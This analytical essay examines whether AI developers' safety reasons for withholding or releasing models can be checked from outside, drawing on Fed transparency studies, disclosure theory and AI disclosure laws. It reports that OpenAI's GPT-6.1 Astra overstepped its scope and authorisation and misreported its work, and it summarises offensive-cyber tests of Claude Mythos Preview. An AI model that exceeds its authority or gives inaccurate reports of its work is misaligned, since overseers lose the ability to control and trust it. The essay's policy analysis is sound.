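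The evidence on dissent is weaker than the rest. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics each member discussed, using a statistical model trained on Meade's data. By this measure, dissent across the whole committee did not change detectably. It fell slightly among newcomers relative to veterans, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the text into 70 topics rather than 40. When they compared newcomers and veterans using Meade and Stasavage's own measure, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The drop in questions and statements is larger. Some of the average drop may come from the Fed's light editing of the transcripts after 1993, but editors had no obvious reason to cut newcomers' remarks more than other people's.

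Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence to judge whether the committee's advice got better or worse. A member counted as influential if other members, especially influential ones, went on to discuss the topics he or she had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed conformity, but cautioned that this doesn't prove monetary policy improved. I would put the caution more strongly, because a member can change the subject of a discussion without improving it.

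Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of the advice directly. They modeled how members trade off their policy views, private information and reputations, and fitted the model to deliberations from 1970 to 2008. Dissent fell on average under transparency, as in the earlier work, but the estimated probability that a member recommended the right policy rose. Transparency did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms. Unlike Hansen, they doubt that effort matters much, because members already have large staffs. They argue instead that members who want to look competent and unbiased suppress their policy biases. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including what counts as the right policy, but it is a third reason not to treat a fall in dissent as a fall in quality.

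The real argument may also have moved to unrecorded conversations, which none of these measures would detect. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to one-on-one discussions before the meetings. Swank and colleagues give a formal model in which experts hide their disagreements this way to look competent, and point out that dissent fell most among the Fed's governors, who work in the same building in Washington. The governors' voiced dissents dropped from 17 to 5, while those of the regional Reserve Bank presidents, who did not attend the governors' preliminary discussions, dropped from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, remembered the governors' meeting the day before as "a much truer give-and-take" than the official one.

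This is suggestive, but Meyer arrived after the change and couldn't say whether the private discussions were new. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis excluding every governor except Greenspan, and their main results became stronger, so private meetings can't explain everything that changed.

This evidence gives fairly good support to the second premise of the candour argument, that publicity changes what advisers say, even with a five-year delay. It gives little support to the claim that publicity makes the advice worse overall, and two of the studies suggest the opposite.

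### How far the Fed resembles an AI company

OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the Fed's chair has in practice had nearly as much power over its policy committee. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the committee's final decisions have historically reflected the chair's preferred policy change almost one-for-one. Hansen and colleagues describe the committee under Greenspan as much like an advisory group with a single decision-maker. Both groups also consist of experts who care what other experts think of them.

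But the Fed's members are much harder to remove. A governor's full term lasts 14 years and a Reserve Bank president's lasts five, whereas OpenAI's management appoints its safety advisers for only a year. An adviser with such a short term may worry more about management's reaction than the public's, and confidentiality doesn't help with that because management sees the advice anyway. Even at the Fed, people held back while the meetings were still secret. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former Reserve Bank president, as saying that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". The remark appeared in a 1987 book, six years before anyone knew about the transcripts.

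Publication could even help an adviser who fears the boss, because a chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss somebody whose warning was about to become public. But safety advisers at an AI company have to fear a plaintiff's lawyer reading their doubts aloud in court, which the Fed's members mostly don't. I don't know which effect would be larger, and the Fed studies can't settle it.

The decisions differ too. The FOMC makes much the same decision eight times a year, and everybody eventually sees what happened to inflation and unemployment. A company might make only a few major release decisions a year, about models that differ from one another, and if it withholds a model, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had been released. The discipline that Hansen and colleagues found depends on outsiders being able to tell good preparation from bad, which may be harder with AI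 release decisions.

The Fed experiment also tested the publication of near-verbatim transcripts, the most intrusive form of disclosure available. The committee already published its members' votes before 1993. None of the studies gives much reason to withhold a one-page recommendation or a count of dissents, though the 27 voiced dissents that never became votes suggest such a count would understate disagreement. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee spends the first day of its meeting in free debate and the second reading out prepared positions, and the Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. A developer could similarly keep its advisers' discussion private and publish their written positions. An eight-year delay would be far too long to help a customer choose a model, but even a two-year delay would let people judge a company's record.

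### What the public will accept

If publishing the deliberation has drawbacks, publishing a careful explanation instead might do nearly as much good, depending on the benefit sought. Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist in Gothenburg, and several colleagues studied one possible benefit, people's willingness to accept a decision and the way it was made. They gave participants short fictional accounts of decision-making in schools and varied how much the accounts revealed.

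De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept a decision-making process when they had some insight into the reasoning. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could gain a good deal of legitimacy by carefully justifying the outcome afterwards. Full openness did better only when the debate people saw was respectful and rational. The published version, *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, warns that the effects of transparency reforms are hard to predict and that it is naive to assume a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy.

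A later experiment, De Fine Licht's *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), bears more directly on dangerous AI models. De Fine Licht argues that transparency does less for legitimacy when a decision trades something off against human life or well-being. People dislike seeing anyone weigh lives against money, so openness about it may not reassure them. The study compared full openness with reasons given afterwards among 1,032 participants, according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). A decision to release a model that might help someone build a weapon is such a trade-off.

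Secrecy can also reduce public support. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a survey experiment on a representative panel in Germany prompted by the public argument over two transatlantic trade agreements, found that people thought less of a policy when the negotiations behind it were not transparent. This is reasonably consistent with the Gothenburg results, since giving a good explanation for secrecy is different from giving none.

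These studies give companies a sensible reason to explain their decisions. But they measure acceptance, and people who haven't seen the deliberation can accept a well-written explanation even if it doesn't give the real reason. Participants in a school vignette also have little at stake, and nobody tells them that the explanation is false, as a competitor or a former employee might in a real dispute over a model.

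### When silence is bad news

Readers can sometimes learn from a refusal to publish. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how buyers can infer nearly everything about a product from a seller's silence.

Suppose many companies have each given a safety reason for a release decision, and each holds a report on the evidence. The report's quality, *q*, ranges from 0 if the evidence gives the reason no support to 1 if it gives full support, and every value in that range is equally likely. Each company wants readers to think as well of its evidence as possible. It can publish the report or stay silent, but it can't fake one.

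If every company stayed silent, readers would assume each company's report was of average quality, 0.5. Every company with a report above 0.5 would then gain by publishing it. Once they did, readers would know that the remaining reports were between 0 and 0.5, and would assume 0.25. Companies with reports above 0.25 would then want to publish, and so on, until only a company with the worst possible report had no reason to publish. Readers would be right to assume that any silent company had such a report.

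The argument that a company's silence reveals something works only if publishing has no downside for the company, readers can verify the report, and they know that the company has one it could publish. Confidential advice often fails the verification condition. A laboratory can repeat a test, but outsiders can't easily tell a frank memo from one written for publication. The argument therefore applies better to supporting evidence than to advice.

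The third condition matters most for confidentiality. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that companies with bad news can stay silent if readers think they might have nothing to disclose. To outsiders, a company that isn't allowed to publish, or can't do so safely, looks the same as one with nothing to show.

Let *p* be the probability that a company can publish its report. With probability 1 − *p* a genuine security or legal problem prevents it, and for now assume that such problems are equally common whatever the quality of the report. Companies that can publish will do so if their quality is above some threshold *t*. Two kinds of company then stay silent:

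- those that can't publish, which make up a share 1 − *p* of all companies and have an average quality of 1/2;
- those that could publish but have quality below *t*, which make up a share *pt* and have an average quality of *t*/2.

Readers who see only silence expect the average quality of the two groups together:

E(quality | silence) = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A company exactly at the threshold must gain nothing from publishing or from staying silent, so *t* has to equal this average. Multiplying out gives

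*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

If half of all companies can publish, *t* is 0.41. If nine in ten can, it is 0.24.

| Probability *p* that a company can publish | Threshold *t*, which is also the quality that readers assume from silence | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of the silent companies that could have published |
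|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A company whose evidence is almost worthless, with a quality of 0.05, keeps quiet. If half of all companies have a real excuse for silence, readers estimate the quality of its evidence at 0.41. If only one in ten has an excuse, they estimate it at 0.24. Broad grounds for secrecy protect companies with weak evidence because they make it plausible that a silent company is hiding something harmless.

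Narrowing the grounds for confidentiality hurts some honest companies. Companies that really can't publish have evidence that averages 0.5, but readers estimate it at 0.41 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. These companies would benefit from a way to prove that their excuse is real without showing the report.

The assumption that excuses are unrelated to quality is probably wrong for models withheld as too dangerous. The best evidence that a model can break into hospitals is a working method for doing so, which nobody should publish. Suppose the companies that can't publish have an average quality of 0.75 instead of 0.5. With *p* at 0.5, the threshold then rises from 0.41 to 0.58. Readers should then think better of silence, which also makes it easier for a company to hide a poor report. A company that releases a model on the ground that its safeguards work has less of a security excuse,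 because it could usually publish how many testers tried to get past them, for how long, and how often they succeeded.

*p* also differs for each item in the file. It may be low for attack details or legal advice, so readers can infer little from their absence. For the number of dissents it should be close to 1, since a company can publish a number without helping attackers or competitors, and without naming anyone. If the company decided case by case whether to publish, silence about dissent would then look bad. A company that announces unanimous advice for its models in January and March, but doesn't mention the advice for its model in June, has probably revealed that somebody objected in June. If it had adopted a rule years earlier of never describing the advice, readers could infer nothing about that model from its silence in June. OpenAI, which never promised to publish its advisers'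 recommendations, is closer to the second case, so its silence about what they recommended for Astra is very weak evidence that they disagreed.

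## Models withheld on safety grounds

Companies have given safety reasons for withholding language models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released a small version immediately, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and two larger ones in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

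This doesn't show that the fear was unreasonable in February. Until November people had only the smaller versions, and text written by a model carries no label, so OpenAI could easily have missed some misuse. But the staged release made the safety reason easier to test than withholding the model entirely would have, because everyone could observe the effects of each version before the next one came out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about Anthropic's stock market listing, is more critical and treats GPT-2 as the start of a long habit of promoting models by calling them dangerous. It adds that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team that built GPT-2.

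### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a similar decision about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It would not make the model generally available, but would offer it through a programme called Project Glasswing to selected organisations that maintain important software. The programme's terms allow partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which would help attackers as well as defenders if anyone could use it. Even the official account therefore allows for reasons other than safety.

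The factual claim has the best support. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from an older test, Cybench, on all ten attempts, though Anthropic now considers that test too easy to be informative.

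A third test used an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, in 50 categories, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it far more reliably, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. After Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, one of the barriers a real attacker would have to get through, so a successful attack in the test would not have been enough to take over someone's computer.

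Outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name, tried an early version of the model on simulated networks with outdated software and reused passwords. It was the first model to break through one of these networks from start to finish. It also completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. But it failed against a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The card's fairly narrow conclusion is that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security without human help.

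A tester's own report would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's summary of it. Still, Anthropic included the failures, which a company that wanted to exaggerate the danger would have had good reason to leave out.

Testing small open models, which anyone can download and run, is another way to check whether Mythos Preview is exceptional. If they could find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview would protect people much less. The comparison is fair only if both models start with the same information. A researcher who shows a small model the 20 lines of code that contain a flaw has already done most of the searching, and should also report how often the model raises a false alarm over 20 harmless lines. Anthropic's own figures need the same caution, because CyberGym describes the flaw in advance and the Firefox test supplies the crashes. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found unknown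 flaws in major operating systems and browsers is better evidence of its ability to search unaided, and the makers of those programs can check the claim.

The standard that Anthropic applied is harder to find. Anthropic states in a footnote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. Under that policy, the company assessed known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone had the model.

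Anthropic may deserve credit for being more cautious than its rules required. But this also means that outsiders had no written rule to test the decision against and can't predict whether the company will treat the next model with similar skills the same way.

The card reveals little about who decided on the restriction. It describes the process for the risk assessment under the policy, in which experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. But about the restriction itself, Anthropic writes only that "we decided", so an outsider can't tell whether the officer recommended it or whether anyone objected.

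Even if Mythos Preview had a dangerous skill, Anthropic could in principle have released it widely with classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It used them only for monitoring, because blocking would have hindered the defenders it had chosen. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the announcement's explanation that Anthropic first needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". He found the risks credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off. To check whether the safeguards were inadequate in April, outsiders would need the classifiers' test results from that month.

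The restriction was also worth imposing only if it worked. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. If that is right, it weakens the case for relying on a closed list of partners, though a leak to one group still gives far fewer people access than a public release would.

### Safety, computing capacity or publicity

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Existing Mythos users got a separate version, Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The release fits the condition for change that Anthropic gave in April, but that condition required only "progress", so almost any new safeguard would have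 met it.

In a more specific part of the April plan, Anthropic wrote that its widely available models with strong hacking skills would block requests such as writing computer worms, and in many or most cases requests to develop exploits. Anyone with access to Fable 5 could check this by making such requests.

The release nine weeks later doesn't show why Anthropic had waited. Safeguards may have improved by June, but the supply of chips may have improved too. Tech Trenches favours a third explanation, that Anthropic wanted publicity, because calling a model too dangerous for the public also implies that it is very good.

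| Observation | If safety was decisive | If computing capacity was decisive | If publicity was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity | Expected | Surprising, since a cap on total use would have been enough | Expected |
| Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, some of them nonprofits | Expected | Slightly surprising, since the best-paying customers would normally come first | Expected, since famous partners attract attention |
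| Anthropic published the model's failures | Expected | No bearing | Slightly surprising |
| A public version with safeguards followed in June | Expected | Expected once chips arrived, though not the safeguards | Expected |
| Anthropic lost part of its lead over competitors | Expected | Surprising, since it had nothing to sell sooner | Surprising, unless the attention was worth more |

The second row relies on *Expanding Project Glasswing*, in which Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A company trying to protect as many people as possible would have reason to choose such partners, but so would one looking for impressive names.

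The last row relies on an October X post, quoted by Tech Trenches, in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic had lacked the chips for a wider release, it would have given up little by waiting, so his remark suggests that capacity wasn't the constraint. This is weak evidence because Amodei wrote the post months after the decision and a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when he had good reason to present the delay as a sacrifice.

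His dates may also overstate the delay. Counting from 24 February, when staff first got an early version of the model, gives 15 weeks, but few companies would sell a model on the day their own staff first try it. The delay is nine weeks if counted from 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card.

Capacity is therefore a poor explanation by itself, mainly because of the limits on use. But capacity and safety could each have been enough on their own to make Anthropic withhold the model, in which case neither was decisive. The best evidence would be Anthropic's plans from March, before it announced anything. If it had reserved enough chips for a spring launch, that would strongly support the safety explanation. The publicity explanation is harder to test, because a company seeking attention would have done most of the same things as one worried about hackers.

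### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave a different kind of safety reason in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. The second problem could be anything from vague summaries to false reports.

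Anthropic's reason in April concerned what a model can do, which one clear success is enough to prove. OpenAI's reason concerned how often a model tends to do something, and judging that takes many trials and a pass mark. Jain's statement to the press included neither a rate nor a pass mark. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't supply a pass mark either, because its High and Critical thresholds apply to dangerous capabilities. "Didn't quite meet the bar" could therefore mean that the model overstepped its instructions once in 50 tasks or once in 50,000.

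If the threshold were one violation in 1,000 tasks, a model that violated its limits at exactly that rate would have about a 74% chance of completing 300 test tasks without a violation. With about 3,000 tasks, that chance would fall to 5%. An outsider would therefore need to know how many tasks OpenAI ran, how many involved violations, and what counted as a violation.

Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and finishing the work. A model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely exceeds its authority, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. A score for staying within scope therefore means little without a score for finishing the work, because a company could meet almost any bar for scope by accepting a model that finishes less. OpenAI had presumably decided how much laziness it would tolerate, but outsiders would find that judgment the hardest part of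 the standard to reconstruct.

The obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI feared bad publicity. A few days before the announcement, it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Another incident so soon after that and the Hugging Face attack would have been embarrassing. But this explanation competes with the stated reason less than a chip shortage would, because OpenAI had to fear such an incident only if the model was likely to exceed its authority. Without the safety problem, most of the publicity problem would have disappeared too, so safety could have been decisive even if executives thought mostly about publicity.

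OpenAI could make its reason testable by publishing the violation rate, which would not help attackers or competitors. If OpenAI later releases the model or a successor, readers could compare the rates before and after to see whether it fixed the problem or relaxed its safety standard.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed some of its own work. The postponements were separate decisions that were made for different reasons and ended differently, though news reports tended to describe them as one six-week pause.

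| What Anthropic held back | Stated reason | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of its next model, moved from November to January | To protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve, with no date |
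| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | When that work is done |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay on the classifiers but applies the six weeks to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps the six weeks separate from the release. A reader who confuses the two would expect the classifiers to be ready in January and might accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it hadn't made. If training began on time, the reader might also assume the classifiers had passed.

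Tech Trenches doubts that anyone could check the training delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. This is a little too strong, because the same post reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The filing also shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the November essay. According to the post, though, the filing gave protection against theft as the only reason, and the essay added alignment. Anthropic may have found the second reason after the filing, or may have had both and chosen the one that investors would care about. Outside evaluators whom Anthropic has given employee-like access might be able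 to establish the dates.

The release pause is harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which is consistent with a pause that began later or applied only to more capable models. But the passage on the pause doesn't name the launches it postponed, so an outsider doesn't know which products were due, or when, and can't compare the plan with what happened.

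A delay is better evidence of motive the more the company stands to lose by it. Amodei described the six weeks as substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and was up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it, as Tech Trenches concedes.

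Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to launches and financing events, but admits that this can't prove anyone timed them. There were at least six such events from June to November: a confidential filing for the share sale around 1 June, the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, a new Opus model on 22 September, the public filing on 26 October, the new models of 9 November and the listing on 19 November. The post lists three warnings for the period (4 June, 12 September and 30 November), and eleven days is the narrowest window that places all three near an event. About half of the days in those six months fall within eleven days of an event, so three warnings placed at random would all be that close about one time in eight. This is slight evidence at best that the warnings were timed.

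A company might also understate its reason. Nolan reported rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts thought exaggerated. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. If one had, the stated reason would be incomplete and make the danger look smaller, and suspecting the company of seeking publicity would mislead critics.

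By January, Anthropic will be able to cite a lot of safety activity. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists more than 100 additional employees moving to safety projects, over 18,000 internal security flaws found and fixed, and new computing clusters with highly restricted access. If the figures are right, Anthropic is committing real resources, but the figures measure effort rather than results. Ten serious flaws or a thousand could remain after 18,000 are fixed, and moving engineers to alignment work doesn't show that a model has become better aligned.

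Starting the training in January would also reveal little. Suppose an outsider thinks the January review is equally likely to be genuine or a formality. If a genuine review would allow an on-time start 80% of the time, and a formality always would, an on-time start lowers the outsider's confidence that the review is genuine only from 50% to 44%. An extension would be more informative if Anthropic explained which requirement it had missed and the real cause wasn't a late delivery of chips.

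Better evidence would require Anthropic to set a standard before the review. To test the security of the weights, it could hire outside specialists to try to steal a dummy file from the new clusters, and publish in advance how long they will have and what counts as failure. For the classifiers, it could publish the share of dangerous requests they miss, the share of harmless requests they block, and how long skilled attackers take to get past them, along with the level it requires for each. Alignment is the hardest of the three to test because researchers disagree about how to measure it, but Anthropic could at least name the tests it will use and the results that would make it wait longer. It could do all this without publishing its advisers' recommendations or any detail of the flaws they found.

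## What developers must disclose and what they may hide

Most of what outsiders know about Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra comes from statements Anthropic and OpenAI chose to make. The law now requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois' SB 315 begin a year later. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how they can do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

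None of these rules makes a developer tell the public why it released a model, and they require even less when it withholds one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish a reason for its decision? | No | No | The official summary lists no such duty | No, but it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification |
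| Must it publish the evidence? | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of risk assessments, and something about the audit results | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk |
| Must it publish the advice? | No | No | The official summary lists no such duty | No, but it must describe to the AI Office how it decided |
| Who has a right to the unredacted text? | No agency | No agency | An outside auditor | The AI Office, unless national security law forbids it |
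| On what grounds may it remove text? | Trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | It may redact, but not from the auditor | From the public version, to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| What can a false statement cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Violations of the act cost up to $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to official requests |

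### California's law

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report.

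Outsiders therefore see the standard and part of the evidence. The company has to publicly justify only its redactions and material changes to its framework. It has 30 days to publish a changed framework, so it could perhaps relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and explain the change a month later.

According to the California State Assembly, committee amendments to the bill would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and document what they did about it. Readers could then have compared the evidence with the rule directly. The enacted law requires only a summary of the results and doesn't specify how much the summary must contain.

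SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that withholds a model from everyone therefore does not have to publish a report about it. It must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

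Safety advisers have a protected route to the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An adviser who believed the company had lied about its framework could report it. But the law also exempts these reports from public records requests, and it doesn't protect contractors, although an earlier draft did.

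### Redactions

A developer may redact a document it publishes under California's SB 53 only if the redaction is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Protecting frank discussion isn't on the list of permitted reasons for redaction, so a developer couldn't black out an adviser's doubts on that ground alone. In practice this hardly matters, because the law doesn't require any document in which those doubts would appear.

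SB 53 gives no agency an express right to see what a developer redacts. An outsider can complain that a redaction looks too broad but can't show that it was unnecessary. Developers must keep the unredacted text, however, so the Attorney General could still obtain it in a later lawsuit.

New York copied these provisions almost word for word, as New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website would have gone further by letting the Attorney General request a company's unredacted safety protocol without suing. The amended bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits that clause and instead creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive confidential summaries and incident reports. The office may consider additional publication requirements if they would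 help safety and transparency, so it could in principle require developers to publish reasons or the number of dissents without a new law.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a private, independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's framework requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get unredacted versions of published materials. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to unredacted copies of the audit reports, though developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years after that. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists publication requirements for audit results. An auditor could discover that a company skipped a review its framework promised, but a company could pass the audit without showing that it had a good reason for releasing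 the model.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the whistleblower rules and the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state begin in January 2027, while the duties on frameworks and audits begin in January 2028. An Illinois audit of a decision made in 2026 is therefore unlikely.

### What Europe asks for in private

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a stated reason. Before placing a covered model on the market, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The report must include a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the safety margins used, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company made the decision to proceed and whether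 outside evaluators influenced it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the same pattern, which is why it covers justifications in more detail than the older Preparedness Framework.

This is nearly the whole stated reason, including a condition for change, plus some information about the decision process. An official could check whether the conclusion follows from the test results and ask about any gap. But the company doesn't have to hand over its advisers' recommendations, and its description of how it made a decision could be a paragraph naming the committees involved.

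The public may see much less than EU officials do. Signatories to the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and EU officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive. A model that never reaches the European market needs no model report, so the Code also requires less disclosure about withheld models than about released ones.

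### What companies promise on top

Some voluntary promises go further than the statutes. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for decisions to deploy, which SB 53 doesn't require. Google DeepMind made a more cautious commitment in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, the company "may" publish information about its compliance, may redact it, and may give unredacted versions to outside testers or government agencies. This wording is looser still, and it makes the promise hard to break.

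Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed reporting schedule of these. Version 3.0, which applied when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The reports also cover internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones, including, at a minimum, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a much more capable model appears between reports, Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

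In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the supplementary report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted text that might help people misuse the model and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Under the second test, Anthropic must weigh the public's interest against its own, which SB 53 doesn't require. But "commercially sensitive" is broader than "trade secret", and Anthropic does the weighing itself.

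One-sentence footnotes mark some of the removed passages. They give intellectual property as the reason but don't describe what kind of information is missing. A reader can't tell whether a redaction near the discussion of earlier models hides a training method or an awkward result. Adding "details of a training technique" to the footnote would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

Anthropic provides one check that the American statutes lack. Its technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team can read the unredacted text, so an engineer who knows that a redaction hides a failed test can at least object. Some outside reviewers will also be able to read it, and Anthropic asks them to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

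The report has sections on evidence, risk pathways and the overall assessment. Like the system card, it has no section on who recommended what or who disagreed, so it doesn't amount to a decision record.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the contents of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

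The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could raise its score with promises it doesn't keep. Several frameworks have also changed since they were scored. Still, the scoring showed that almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. If a company without such a limit says the remaining risk is acceptable, an outsider couldn't prove it wrong, even with perfect test results.

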